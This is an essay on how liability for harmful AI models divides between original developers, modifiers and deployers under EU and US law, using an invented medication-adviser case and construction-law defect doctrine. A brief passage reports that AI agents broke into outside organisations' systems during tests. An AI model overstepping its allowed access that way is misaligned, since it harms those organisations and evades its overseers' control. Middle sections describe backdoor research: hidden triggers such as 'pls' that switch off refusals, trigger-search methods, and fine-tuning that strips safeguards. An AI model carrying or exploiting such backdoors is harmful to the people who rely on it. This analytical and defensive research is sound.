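# Dividing Liability for Harmful AI Models Between Original Developers and Later Modifiers

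## Base models, modifiers and the liability rules that apply to them

Liability for a harmful AI model is the legal duty to compensate the people the model injures. Assigning it is difficult because few AI products now have a single maker. The original developer trains and releases a general-purpose model, called the base model. Modifiers then change the model or the system around it, and a deployer puts the result to use. The deployer may be a modifier or a separate company that has changed nothing.

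Hopkins, Cen and colleagues (2025), in *AI Supply Chains*, give the example of an app that transcribes and summarises doctors' visits. One organisation trains the language model, the app's developer trains it further, and two unrelated hospitals supply the data for that second round, so at least four organisations have contributed before a doctor opens the app. Hopkins and colleagues liken a further-trained model to a soup, because it is hard to tell from the finished product alone which ingredient did what, and different combinations could have led to the same behaviour. This is a problem for liability law, where the usual approach is to find the faulty part first and then whoever made it.

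### How models are built and changed

A model is a mathematical function that turns inputs into outputs, and its behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers called weights. Training means running huge amounts of data through the model and adjusting the weights a little each time so its predictions improve. Fine-tuning continues that process on a new and usually much smaller dataset, such as a set of medical records, which changes the weights again.

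Modifiers also have cheaper options. An adapter is a small block of extra weights that the modifier trains without changing the original ones. The modifier can distribute it as a separate file, and a user can remove it. With retrieval, which also leaves the weights unchanged, software looks up relevant documents when a question arrives and adds them to the model's input. A wrong answer may therefore come from a faulty source, such as an outdated drug database, rather than from the model. A system prompt is a standing written instruction that the model receives before the user's question. Distillation trains a second model on the outputs of a first, which can carry over much of the first model's behaviour without copying its weights.

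These techniques differ in how much of the original developer's work they keep. Editing the system prompt leaves the developer's weights unchanged. A distilled model may contain none of those weights, although it may still have learned the original model's mistakes.

How a modifier gets access to the model also affects how much control the developer keeps. Many developers keep the weights on their own computers and sell access through an online service, so they can watch for misuse, add filters, correct the model or switch it off. They can also change something without warning the customer. Hopkins and colleagues point out that an upstream update can break products built on the model, and that the downstream companies may be unable to undo the damage. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model and run them on other machines, where the developer can neither see what happens to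 them nor recall them. The copy stays the same until its holder changes it. The holder can also remove the safeguards, meaning the training or filters intended to stop the model from giving harmful help.

### The case of Alder, Birch and Cedar

One invented case will test each rule. Alder, a company that trains models, releases an open-weight model commercially in the EU in January 2027. A second company, Birch, downloads the model, fine-tunes it into a medication adviser and releases the adviser in March 2029. Cedar, a group of clinics, deploys the adviser in 2030. In 2034 the adviser's advice injures a patient.

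By then Alder's model is seven years old and Birch's version is five. The facts don't establish where the bad advice came from. It might have come from Alder's training data, Birch's fine-tuning, the way Cedar set up the system, or two of these together.

### Negligence and strict liability

The patient could sue on two grounds. The first is negligence, which is liability for harm that someone causes by failing to take reasonable care. The patient would have to show that Alder, Birch or Cedar owed a duty of care, did less than a reasonable organisation in its position would have done, and thereby caused the injury. The outcome would depend on each organisation's conduct, such as what tests Birch ran, what Alder knew about its model's weaknesses, and whether Cedar's doctors checked the advice.

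Under strict product liability, the patient has to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the injury, but not that the manufacturer was careless. If Birch tested its adviser conscientiously and the adviser still recommended a dangerous combination of drugs, Birch would have a good defense to a negligence claim but possibly none to a strict liability claim.

Injured people can seldom find out what went wrong inside a factory. Ramakrishnan notes in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that this difficulty helped give rise to strict product liability in the United States. Few products, if any, present the difficulty more than a model whose own makers cannot fully explain its outputs.

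### The Product Liability Directive

*Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), known as the Product Liability Directive, is the basis for strict liability for AI in the EU. It replaces a 1985 directive, under which lawyers disputed whether software was a product. The new definition of "product" explicitly includes software.

The Directive applies to products that a company places on the EU market or puts into service after 8 December 2026. This wording comes from a correction of May 2026 and is consistent with the repeal of the old directive, which still governs products placed on the market before 9 December 2026. The applicable rules depend on when the product was released, not when the harm occurred, so a model released in the summer of 2026 stays under the old rules even if it first hurts someone in 2033. Alder's release in January 2027 falls under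 the new ones. Placing on the market means first supplying a product in the course of a commercial activity, whether or not anyone pays, so a free download from a company can count. Free and open-source software supplied outside any commercial activity is exempt.

A product is defective if it lacks "the safety that a person is entitled to expect" or that the law requires. Courts must consider all the circumstances, including the product's instructions, its reasonably foreseeable use, the needs of the people it is meant for, and any ability to keep learning after release. The injured person bears the burden of proof, but the Directive lightens it. If a claim is plausible, a court can order the defendant to disclose evidence. If technical complexity still makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that a defect, a causal link or both are likely, the court must presume them. The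 defendant may rebut the presumption.

The main defendants under the Directive are the manufacturer of the product and the manufacturer of a defective component. Importers and others in the supply chain can also be liable, and a company that substantially modifies someone else's product can itself count as a manufacturer. The list does not include deployers as such. If Cedar merely uses Birch's adviser in its own clinics, without supplying it to anyone else or substantially modifying it, Cedar probably falls outside the Directive. In *Neue Produkthaftung*, a guide for small Austrian software firms, Januschewsky (2026) similarly concludes that a tax adviser who drafts letters to clients with ChatGPT does not become a manufacturer by using the tool, though she remains liable for errors in the letters under the ordinary rules.

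Only natural persons can claim, and only for certain kinds of damage:

- death or personal injury, including medically recognised harm to psychological health;
- damage to property, other than the defective product itself and property used exclusively for professional purposes;
- destruction or corruption of data that are not used for professional purposes.

Financial losses are covered if they result from one of these harms, as when the patient cannot work after the injury. Because Cedar is a company, it could not use the Directive to recover the cost of replacing the adviser or repairing its patient records.

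Two time limits apply to the patient's claim. The limitation period is the time allowed for suing, and it usually starts when the injured person discovers the harm or should have discovered it. Under the European Union's Directive, it lasts three years and starts only once the person knows, or ought to know, of the damage, the defect and the identity of a company that can be held liable. If the patient injured in 2034 could not have known all three before June 2035, the limitation period would run to June 2038. The repose period, which EU law calls an expiry period, sets a final deadline counted from the product's release, whether or not any harm has appeared. The Directive sets this period at ten years in most cases. A patient can lose the claim because the repose period has ended, even if the limitation period has not.

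### Transposition by the member states

A directive binds governments, not companies, so each member state has to turn it into national law, in this case by 9 December 2026. On the blog Inside Privacy, lawyers at Covington counted three states that had done so by mid-August (Croatia, Hungary and Lithuania) and another eight that had published bills, including Germany. The Bundesregierung's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026) began Germany's first comprehensive reform of product liability since 1989. Parliament passed the law on 8 October, and it appeared in the official gazette on 27 October. Austria was much further behind. According to Januschewsky, consultation on the ministry's draft ended on 12 November, and on 4 December the parliament's website still showed no government bill.

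Someone injured by a new product in a state that is late in transposing the Directive cannot sue a private company on the Directive's text alone, and must hope that the courts can interpret the old national law consistently with the Directive. This problem should no longer affect Cedar's patient by 2034.

Some differences between countries will last because the Directive allows them. The most important for AI concerns the development-risk defence, which frees a manufacturer from liability if it proves that scientific and technical knowledge at the time was not enough to discover the defect. Nine of the countries in the Covington survey keep this defence, including Germany and the Netherlands, sometimes with exceptions for particular sectors, but Finland's draft omits it. Alder might therefore avoid liability in Germany but have to pay in Finland for the same flaw. Denmark's draft adds fault-based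 liability for distributors, who would have to prove that they were not careless.

### Claims outside the Directive

The European Union's Directive leaves national claims in contract and negligence untouched. The patient could sue Cedar for careless treatment, and Cedar could sue Birch over their contract. National law, including each country's rules on fault and proof, also governs losses that the Directive does not cover, such as those of a business harmed by an AI system.

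The United States has no counterpart to the Directive. Liability there falls mainly under tort law, the law of civil wrongs, which state courts have largely developed case by case. Ramakrishnan finds that negligence is the only kind of tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers under existing law. Strict product liability might apply too, but no state court has clearly settled whether software is a product or a service. Early lawsuits are under way, many over suicides that families attribute to chatbots, and Character Technologies and Google have agreed to settle several. These suits mostly concern companies that offer a chatbot directly to the public, so they provide little guidance on a dispute between an original developer and a stranger who downloaded its model's weights.

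Legislatures have begun to make limited changes to liability law. California no longer lets a defendant argue that the AI acted autonomously, and has given people a right to sue over certain injuries from companion chatbots. A bill in the US Congress would create a federal claim against AI developers based on product liability principles.

Most legal scholars who write about AI have wanted a stricter rule than negligence, but Ramakrishnan defends negligence, with reservations. Product liability usually requires a commercial sale or distribution, so it may exclude many open-source releases, as well as models that are stolen or that a company uses only internally. Negligence covers any activity that poses a foreseeable risk of injury. It also lets a court consider a model's benefits to people other than its developer, which a stricter rule might suppress. The drawback is that the injured person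 has to prove carelessness. Ramakrishnan would ease that burden by letting a jury infer carelessness from a clear malfunction of the model, without further evidence. This change would bring negligence somewhat closer to the European approach, at least for the worst failures. It would help Cedar's patient less if the adviser's mistake was subtle.

### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

Alongside the new product rules, the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022 that would have made negligence claims easier to prove. Claims would still have depended on fault, but courts could have ordered the disclosure of evidence about high-risk AI systems and, under certain conditions, presumed that a defendant's fault had caused the system's harmful output. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 as part of a drive to simplify EU law.

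AI liability came up again in the autumn of 2026, after AI agents from several companies had broken into outside organisations' systems during tests. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the parties supporting the Commission's president split over the issue in the European Parliament on 22 October. The Socialist Alex Agius Saliba called the withdrawal of the directive "a big mistake" and asked for it to be brought back. Kim van Sparrentak, a Green, wanted a liability act that also covers the development and testing of AI, and compared harmful models to phone chargers that explode. Arba Kokalari of the centre-right replied that Europe already has a full rulebook in the AI Act, the EU's general regulation on AI. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) reports that the Commission's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, had made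 the same argument a week earlier at a summit in Dublin.

Van Sparrentak's comparison works better for some harms than for others. If a commercial AI product injures a person at home, the Product Liability Directive already treats its maker much like the maker of a charger. But the Directive leaves a gap for the victims of the break-ins, because they were organisations, which cannot claim under it, and because a model still in testing may never have reached the market.

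One weakness of relying on the AI Act alone is that its sanctions are regulatory and do not compensate injured people. Since August 2026 the Commission's AI Office has been able to demand information from developers of general-purpose models and fine them. The Act can still help an injured person indirectly, because a court must presume a product defective if it breaches mandatory safety rules meant to prevent the harm in question. Regulation would still be needed alongside liability. Ramakrishnan warns that fear of lawsuits can discourage developers from investigating and disclosing their models' risks, which is a reason to have an outside body check that they do.

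Whatever the Parliament obtains, Cedar's patient will have to ask in 2034 whether Alder, Birch, Cedar or some combination of them is liable for the injury, and how long each remains liable after releasing or deploying a model. Construction law has long dealt with both questions, because a builder's hidden mistake may come to light many years after the handover, in a building that later owners have altered.

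## Latent and patent defects in buildings and in models

In construction law, a patent defect is a flaw that a reasonable inspection at handover would have revealed, and a latent defect is one that it would have missed. Wilkins's *Defect* gives a crack in a wall and missing roof tiles as examples of patent defects. Designing Buildings' *Patent defects in construction* gives a latent example, a problem with foundations that shows only years later, when the building settles and cracks. Under-strength concrete is usually latent too, because it looks like any other concrete. Missing wall ties, the metal strips that hold the two layers of a cavity wall together, are also usually latent, because the finished wall covers the place where they should be.

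The test is objective. Wilkins explains that a defect is patent if it was observable, even if nobody observed it. An owner who never looked at the roof cannot later claim that its missing tiles were a latent defect.

The distinction helps decide who bears the cost. An owner who could have seen the missing tiles could also have demanded a repair or paid less, so an owner who accepted the building without complaint should arguably bear the loss. Owners cannot bargain over weak concrete that they have no way of checking, so the builder remains responsible for it. Legal systems also often set different time limits for the two kinds of defect.

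### How closely a buyer has to look

The leading English discussion of the test arose from two floods in an industrial unit near Manchester. The gutter between the unit's two roofs had no overflows, and its drains were designed for 75 millimetres of rain an hour instead of the correct 150. The tenants' surveyors inspected the unit before the tenants took the lease, but missed both mistakes.

The England and Wales Court of Appeal, in *Baxall Securities Ltd & Anor v Sheard Walshaw Partnership & Ors* (2002), defined a latent defect as "a concealed flaw". The flaw is the mistake in design or workmanship, not the danger it creates, so the tenants' knowledge that the gutter flooded did not by itself make the mistakes patent. A mistake was latent if it would escape the kind of inspection that the defendant could expect. The court observed that buyers of buildings, unlike buyers of fizzy drinks,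 almost always bring in an expert. A competent surveyor would have noticed that the overflows were missing, so that defect was patent. The drains' inadequate capacity was latent because nobody expected a surveyor to calculate it. The court found that the missing overflows were the only effective cause of both floods, so the architects were not liable for either.

Five years later the same court expressed doubts about its earlier decision in *Pearson Education Ltd v Charter Partnership Ltd*, which Estates Gazette reproduces. Another architect had specified the same inadequate 75 millimetres, and a storm in 2002 ruined a publisher's stock of books. An engineer working for an earlier tenant's insurers had found the mistake in 1995 but never told the people using the warehouse. The court held that a third party's discovery does not make a defect patent to others who neither know of it nor ought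 to know of it, and the architect had to pay £2.1 million.

The judges also questioned whether an architect should escape liability just because another professional could have caught the error. They suggested that if the injured party failed to look after its own property, the natural response would be to reduce its compensation. They did not need to overrule *Baxall*, because no survey could have revealed the flaw in the publisher's warehouse. But their criticism matters for AI, where a developer can nearly always say that someone further down the supply chain should have run more tests.

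### The completed-and-accepted rule

American courts once gave the owner's acceptance much more weight. Under the completed-and-accepted rule, a contractor was no longer liable to third parties after the owner accepted the finished work, even if the contractor had done it carelessly. A California judgment on the legal research site Alexi traces the rule to an 1857 case, in which the court reasoned that owners must have work properly tested before they accept it. An Arkansas decision on vLex lists three reasons courts had given for the rule: contractors owed duties only to the people they had contracted with, the owner alone controlled the building when the injury happened, and the law presumed that the owner had inspected the work and knew its defects.

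The Washington Supreme Court rejected these grounds in *Davis v. Baugh Indus. Contractors, Inc.* (2007). A contractor had buried a network of pipes at a processing plant, and the owner had accepted the work. More than three years later a pipe seemed to be leaking, and a foreman who went into the excavation to find the leak died when concrete blocks fell on him. The trial court applied the rule and dismissed his daughter's claim against the contractor. The Supreme Court reversed and joined the 37 states that had already abandoned the rule.

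The majority pointed out that tort law had long ago stopped limiting a maker's duty of care to its own customers, and that an owner's later carelessness, if foreseeable, no longer frees the original wrongdoer from liability. Modern construction is also too technical to presume that owners will find defects by inspection. Pipes and wiring run underground or inside conduits, and owners hire contractors because they lack the expertise to judge the work. Ending contractors' liability at handover would weaken their incentive to build safely. The judges thought that a fixed final deadline for claims, which Washington already had, was a simpler way to protect contractors from endless uncertainty.

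Justice J.M. Johnson argued in dissent that an owner who picks a cheap product should not be able to sue later because it wears out, and that the parties should be free to settle such risks by contract. This is reasonable for two companies that have negotiated with each other, but weaker when the person harmed had no part in the negotiation. Johnson himself contrasted a building made for one owner with mass-marketed products. An open-weight model that thousands of strangers download on standard terms looks more like a mass-marketed product.

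Some states still apply the rule. Georgia's highest court kept it in 2019, though ConstructionRisk, a website for the building industry, notes an exception for defects hidden from reasonable inspection. The site also reports that a California appeal court applied a similar version in 2012. In these states, liability depends almost entirely on whether a defect is latent or patent, because acceptance transfers liability only for defects the owner could have found.

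Pennsylvania has gone furthest the other way. In *Brown v. City of Oil City* (2023), contractors had rebuilt the steps of a public library, and the concrete soon began to crumble. The city knew within months and told the contractors, but nobody repaired the steps or warned the public. Almost four years after the work ended, a woman tripped on them and died. The Supreme Court of Pennsylvania held that a contractor may be liable to people later injured by its work, even if the danger was obvious and the owner knew about it. The owner's failure to act makes the owner an additional wrongdoer but does not release the contractor. An association of defence lawyers told the court that most other states disagree, listing eight that spare the contractor when the danger is known and two that do not.

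For a claim by Cedar's patient, EU law is closer to the Pennsylvania approach. Under Article 13 of the EU's Product Liability Directive, a company's liability to an injured person is not reduced because a third party's act or omission contributed to the harm. If Alder is liable for a flaw in its base model, it cannot reduce what it owes the patient by showing that Birch should have found the flaw. Whether the flaw was latent or patent matters more in negligence claims and in disputes between Alder and Birch over who ultimately bears the loss.

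### Who inspects a model

The test in *Baxall* depends on the inspection that the defendant could expect, and Alder can expect different inspections from different users. Hobbyists who download its model will only try a few questions. Alder can expect much more from a company like Birch that is building a medication adviser, such as trials on realistic prescriptions with a pharmacist marking the answers. So the same flaw could be patent to Birch and latent to a hobbyist. Cedar's doctors can test the finished adviser on cases where they know the right answer, but they probably have neither the staff nor the tools to examine the weights. The patient, like the person with the fizzy drink, has no realistic way to inspect the product.

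Birch is in some ways far better placed than a house buyer. A surveyor usually gets one visit and may not damage anything. isurv reports that in *Bishop v Watson, Watson and Scoles* (1972), the court held that a surveyor who had agreed to a visual survey had no duty to uncover damp-proof courses to check that they were there. In a later case that Estates Gazette summarises, a surveyor was not negligent because there was no visible sign of rusting wall ties. Birch has the whole of Alder's model, so it can make copies, ask each one a million questions, and cut parts out to see what changes, all without harming the original.

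Even with access to the weights, no one can look through billions of numbers for a mistake as a surveyor looks for a crack. Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *ToxScreen*, measured how much this access helps an inspector. They made about 800 models with backdoors, which are harmful behaviours that appear only when the input contains a hidden trigger. In one type, adding the word "pls" to a dangerous request makes the model answer it instead of refusing. Their imagined inspector has the full weights and knows which behaviour to worry about, but has no training data and no clean copy for comparison. Birch would be in much the same position.

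In the method that worked best, Hughes and colleagues added the real trigger to a pool of about 24,000 random words and word fragments, inserted each candidate into about 150 prompts, and ranked the candidates by how often the bad behaviour followed. The real trigger came first in 14 of 28 test settings and in the top three in 17. Three more sophisticated search methods never found the trigger, but they did find other strings that broke the model's safeguards.

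This amounts to about 3.6 million short runs per setting, which a company selling medical software could probably afford. But the pool already included the trigger. A real inspector could cover single words by trying the whole vocabulary, but a vocabulary of 100,000 entries yields ten billion pairs, and triggers need not be fixed phrases. Some models in ToxScreen give hostile responses whenever a particular person is mentioned. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a model that produces a villain's quotation when a user writes obsessively about Harry Potter, but not when the user merely mentions the books. Even after progress on recovering simpler triggers, *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* (2026) still reports that triggers are hard to detect when they change or depend on such features.

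An inspector may also find a warning sign without finding the flaw. In *Baxall* the surveyors saw water stains on the floor, and the court thought the stains should have led them to ask why the overflows had not worked. Hughes and colleagues similarly found that some of their poisoned models were easy to trick into harmful answers with many kinds of input, and they treat this weakness as a sign of possible tampering. If Birch noticed it and carried on, it would have trouble claiming later that it had no reason to look further. Another of their signals, a shift of up to ten percentage points on a test of truthfulness, would be less useful to Birch because they measured it against a clean version of the same model.

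Reasonable testing for a company like Birch therefore probably includes trying the model on its intended use, running a cheap sweep for one-word triggers, and investigating anything odd. It cannot include finding every trigger, because no known method does that.

### Sorting four flaws

Suppose Alder's documentation states that the model answers 4% of pharmacology questions wrongly. That error rate is patent to Birch because Birch only has to read the documentation to find it. But if the errors cluster in questions about patients with kidney disease, 40% of which the model answers wrongly, the documentation has not disclosed the dangerous weakness.

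The failure with kidney patients would then be undocumented, but ordinary tests would find it. Anyone preparing a medication adviser should test it on kidney disease, which changes the safe dose of many drugs. Under *Baxall*, the flaw is patent to Birch even if Birch never ran the test. Under the reasoning in *Pearson*, Alder should not escape all liability just because Birch was careless too, and this seems the better result if Alder could have run the same test before release. A published report of the problem would strengthen the case against Birch, which ought to follow research on its base model, but a finding kept inside another company would not.

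A trigger that someone planted in Alder's training data is the clearest latent defect of the four. It is already in the model at handover, and the model behaves normally until the trigger appears in an input. Alder may know no more about it than Birch does, if a stranger put the poisoned text on a website from which Alder collected data. A one-word trigger that a routine sweep would expose could fail to count as latent, at least once such sweeps become normal practice.

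The fact that fine-tuning can remove safeguards is harder to classify as latent or patent. *The 'Sure' Trap* (2025) cites several earlier studies that found that training on harmful questions and answers can make a model help with requests it would previously have refused. This finding was public more than a year before Alder's release, and it concerns models in general. It isn't latent in the ordinary sense of the word, because Birch would not need an inspection to learn it, just as a house buyer does not need a surveyor to learn that walls can be knocked down.

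The failure to refuse questions about overdoses is better described as a patent defect in Birch's adviser than as a latent one in Alder's model. It arose during Birch's own training, and Birch could have found it by asking the model the same questions before and after. Birch could reply that the general fact did not warn it that training on harmless pharmacy records would have this effect, but it could have made the comparison without that warning.

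Birch would have a stronger argument if Alder had known that its safeguards were unusually fragile and kept quiet, or if it had told its users that the safeguards would survive fine-tuning. In either case, the hidden flaw is the unusual fragility, which a reasonable modifier could have missed. Without such facts, Birch may still argue that Alder was wrong to release a model whose safeguards are so easy to remove. That argument is about a known design choice, and Alder's answer will depend on what it should have expected others to do with the model.

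### Flaws that nobody could have found

The development-risk defence extends the idea of a hidden flaw by protecting a manufacturer that can prove its product's defect was undiscoverable. Under Article 11(1)(e) of the European Union's Directive, this depends on the objective state of knowledge when the product was released or, if the manufacturer kept control of it afterwards, during that period of control.

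This defence and the rule on latent defects treat concealment in opposite ways. Under the rule, the better a flaw is hidden from the buyer, the stronger the case for holding the builder liable. The defence can free the manufacturer from liability if the flaw is hidden from everyone. A flaw is patent if a competent buyer would find it. If the buyer would miss it but the best available science could reveal it, it is latent and the manufacturer has no defence. If no one could find it, it is still latent, but the manufacturer may not have to pay for it.

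The two legal tests use different standards of knowledge. According to Mondaq's *architects responsibility for latent defects*, the trial judge in the publisher's case relied on evidence of what the surveying profession knew at the time. The Directive looks to scientific and technical knowledge generally, which is a higher standard than a profession's usual practice. Alder could not rely on its own ignorance, or on other developers having skipped the same test.

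A builder sued for negligence can similarly avoid liability for a defect that no one could have known about, because missing it is not careless. In negligence, the injured person has to prove carelessness, whereas under the Directive the manufacturer has to prove that the defect was undiscoverable. If the builder promised concrete of a certain strength and the concrete is weaker, the owner can also sue for breach of contract, regardless of what anyone knew. A development-risk defence would not have helped the architects in the two flooding cases, because a careful designer would have chosen 150 millimetres.

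For Alder, the answer would depend on the kind of trigger. ToxScreen appeared in July 2026, six months before Alder's release, so methods for finding one-word triggers were already public. Alder could also have searched its own training data for suspicious text, which the inspector in ToxScreen could not do. Alder would have a better chance if the trigger depended on a subject or a style of writing. The patient's lawyers would answer that researchers had known about hidden triggers in general for years. The Directive's wording seems to favour Alder, because the test is whether anyone could have discovered the defect that caused the damage, not whether such defects were known to exist. If courts accepted this readily, however, the defence would cover a large share of model failures, because makers know the general types of failure long before they can find each instance.

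Some countries keep the defence but make exceptions to it. Faegre Drinker's *Transposing the EU's New Product Liability Directive* (2026) reports that Germany's bill excludes the defence for products of genetic engineering and that Hungary limits it for pharmaceuticals. A medication adviser is software, so it probably falls under neither exception.

### Whether a model has flaws the way a wall has cracks

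One objection to comparing models with buildings is that a crack in a wall exists however the building is used, while a model's flaw may exist only for certain uses. An invented drug interaction is harmless in a novel but dangerous in a clinic, even if the same model weights produced both.

Many building defects are less like cracks than this suggests. The drains in the flooded warehouses worked in light rain, but they were defective because they could not handle as much rain as they should have. In the publisher's warehouse, even an architect could not have worked out their capacity by looking at them. The experts in *Baxall* agreed that the drains there should have handled 150 millimetres of rain. Nobody has an equivalent figure for a general-purpose model, which people use for poems, tax returns and prescriptions, and this difference matters more than the lack of a visible crack.

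One version of the objection concerns where the flaw is. In *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026) studied models that switch language in response to triggers planted during their original training. They identified the ten attention heads (small components that pass information between words) most involved in processing the trigger, and the ten most involved in choosing the output language normally. The overlap they report works out at three to six heads, depending on the model. The trigger appears to use components that the model needs anyway.

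Attempts to remove the flaw support the same conclusion, at least for some behaviours. When Hughes and colleagues removed half of the attention heads from models with a trigger that switches off refusals, the trigger's success rate fell from about 21% to 10%, and the models kept around three quarters of their score on a general knowledge test. When the trigger instead made a model's tone hostile, removing 90% of the model left the hostility stronger than before, even though the general knowledge score fell to the level of guessing.

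A trigger can still be a defect at handover. It is in the weights that Alder released, every downloaded copy contains it, and it would be a flaw in nearly any product. The law has never required a defect to be a separate, removable part. The objection has more force against treating ordinary unreliability as a defect. If Alder's model invents drug interactions at a rate that would be tolerable in a general assistant, those errors become a defect only when someone offers the model as a source of medical advice. Birch chose to offer it for that purpose and then changed the weights to suit, so Alder will argue that the defective product is Birch's.

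## When a modified model becomes the modifier's product

In EU law, whether the defective product is Alder's or Birch's depends largely on substantial modification, meaning a change large or risky enough that the law treats whoever made it as a manufacturer. The concept comes from rules on machines and other physical goods. A workshop that fits a used lathe with a much stronger motor and sells it has in effect made a new lathe, with dangers the original maker never assessed, whereas one that only repaints the lathe has not. Changes to models are harder to classify, because a quick, cheap change can transform a model's behaviour, and the available tests give conflicting results for many of the changes companies make.

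### The Directive's definition

Article 4(18) of the European Union's Directive covers changes to a product after its release. If EU or national product safety rules already set a threshold for substantial changes, that threshold applies. Otherwise, a change is substantial if it meets two conditions. First, it must alter the product's original performance, purpose or type in a way that the manufacturer's initial risk assessment did not foresee. Second, it must create a new hazard, change the nature of the hazard or increase the level of risk. The legal information service DataGuidance notes that the change can come through a software update or a system's continued learning.

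Birch's fine-tuning changes the purpose of Alder's model and probably raises the risk too. People might have asked the general model about doses, but a clinic is unlikely to have relied on it for prescriptions. It is harder to decide whether the change was "foreseen". Any competent risk assessment of an open-weight model would mention that others may fine-tune it for medicine. If a mention is enough to make a change foreseen, Birch's change is not substantial, and no modification would be substantial if the assessment listed every conceivable change.

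A better reading is that a manufacturer has foreseen a change only if its assessment covers the safety of the changed product. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a paper from the Centre on Regulation in Europe, gives this reading some support. It reduces the Commission's older guidance on product rules, which has almost the same wording as the Directive, to a rule of thumb based on whether a change takes the product outside the "envelope" of the original risk assessment or makes it more dangerous, so that it needs new protective measures. If Alder's documentation merely warns that nobody has tested the model for medical use, Birch's medication adviser is outside the envelope. It would be inside if Alder had tested the model as a base for medication advisers and published the conditions for safe use, and Birch had kept to them.

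Even on this reading, developers have a reason to assess as few uses as possible, since every use they leave out becomes someone else's new product. CERRE notes a similar incentive under the AI Act, where a company's choice of how broadly to assess its system determines how much others must reassess.

### Which safety rules set the threshold

The AI Act is the obvious candidate for a product safety rule with its own threshold. High-risk AI systems must pass a check called a conformity assessment before release. Under Article 3(23), a later change is substantial if it was not foreseen or planned in that assessment and if it either affects compliance with the high-risk rules or alters the purpose that the assessment covered. A change of purpose can therefore meet the second requirement even if it creates no new danger, although such a change would not meet the Directive's own two conditions.

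Hacker and Holweg (2026), in *The regulation of fine-tuning*, want courts to use the AI Act's definition for liability as well. The EU's general regulation on consumer product safety has its own test, but they argue that the AI Act takes precedence because it is more specific. Anyone who becomes a new provider under the Act (its term for the company responsible for a model or system) would then automatically meet the Directive's test of substantial modification. Companies would not have to analyse the same change twice.

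The Act's definition is hard to apply when Birch starts from Alder's base model, though. The base model is not a high-risk system, so there is no conformity assessment to measure a change against. CERRE raises the same problem for general-purpose systems. Hacker and Holweg would extend the definition by analogy. If courts don't, they will probably fall back on the Directive's two conditions.

The definition becomes more useful once Birch has built its adviser. In one of CERRE's examples, a company that builds a recruitment tool on a licensed general-purpose system becomes the provider of a high-risk system because it has given the system a new purpose, even though it has changed none of the weights. Birch's adviser would also be high-risk if EU medical device law requires an outside body to assess it, and Birch's own assessment would then be the baseline for Cedar's changes. The rules for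 high-risk systems take effect in late 2027 or 2028, before Birch's release.

A small change by Cedar might be enough to make the model its product. CERRE describes a personnel department that lowers the cut-off for its shortlist through settings the vendor provides. This changes no code or training data, but it may change the risks. In another example, a hospital's program for scoring surgical risk receives a routine update, and a separate program that monitors patients after surgery gets worse because it relies on those scores. Nobody has modified the second program, and the update to the first is probably not substantial when judged on its own. In June 2026 the Commission was still preparing its guidelines on substantial modification.

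### From modifier to manufacturer

Article 8(2) of the European Union's Directive treats a person as a product's manufacturer if they substantially modify it outside the original manufacturer's control and then make it available on the market or put it into service. The modification also restarts the repose period. Both making available and putting into service require a commercial activity. A hobbyist who strips the safeguards from Alder's model and posts the result for free, outside any business, is therefore not a manufacturer, however dangerous the change. If a company then builds that version into a commercial product, the injured person can sue the company under the Directive, but not the hobbyist.

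Birch may be a manufacturer even without Article 8(2). Article 4(10) covers anyone who develops a product or presents themselves as its manufacturer by putting their name on it, and Birch probably does both. If so, the adviser was Birch's product from the start, and Alder's model was a component of it.

The difference matters because Article 11(1)(g) gives modifiers a defence that ordinary manufacturers lack. A company that counts as a manufacturer only because it modified someone else's product is not liable if it proves that the defect relates to a part its modification did not affect. An ordinary manufacturer is liable for any defective component it built in. A court would probably see an adviser with its own name, interface and purpose as a new product. A company that sells a lightly fine-tuned copy of Alder's model under Alder's name looks more like a modifier.

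### Whether a neural network has unaffected parts

The defence in Article 11(1)(g) makes sense for a lathe. If a workshop replaced only the motor and the owner's hand is caught because an old safety guard had a crack, the workshop can use the defence because its work did not affect the guard. A neural network has no such obvious boundaries between parts. If its parts are its weights, full fine-tuning can leave no part unaffected, because it can shift every weight slightly. An adapter leaves all the original weights unchanged, so a modifier could claim that the whole of Alder's model is an unaffected part. Yet an adapter can change the model's answers just as thoroughly. It would be odd if the defence depended on a technical choice that makes no difference to the patient.

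Searching the network for the responsible component is not much more promising. Lasnier and colleagues found that planted triggers partly use the same attention heads as ordinary language processing. A flaw that certainly came from Alder's training may therefore share components with abilities that Birch retrained.

It seems more workable to treat a part of the model's behaviour as the relevant "part". If Alder's model and Birch's version give the same wrong dose equally often in answer to the same questions, that is some evidence that the fine-tuning did not change the flaw. The modifier has to prove this, and a company that kept no copy of the model it started from would struggle to do so.

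Even good proof may not settle who is liable. Suppose Birch's fine-tuning left the 40% error rate on kidney patients unchanged. Birch would say that the flaw lies in a part it did not affect. Alder would blame Birch's choice of a medical purpose, and it has a defence under Article 11(1)(c) if the defect probably did not exist when it released the model.

If courts accepted both arguments, the patient would have a defective product and no manufacturer to sue. Courts can avoid this by treating the product's purpose as something Birch's modification affected, or by treating Birch as an ordinary manufacturer. Either approach seems better than letting Birch rely on the defense that the errors predate its modification.

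### Whether an open licence amounts to consent

Article 8(2) applies only to modifications outside the original manufacturer's control, and the definition of control creates a problem for open-weight models. Under Article 4(5)(a), a modification is within the manufacturer's control if the manufacturer "authorises or consents to" it, and this expressly includes substantial modifications. An open licence gives everyone permission to modify the model, so on a literal reading Alder has authorised Birch's fine-tuning and everyone else's.

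Under Article 11(2), a manufacturer cannot argue that the defect arose after release if the cause was a substantial modification within its control. Alder could then be liable for a defect that Birch introduced two years later without telling anyone. Birch would no longer count as a manufacturer under Article 8(2), although it would probably remain one as the developer of its own adviser.

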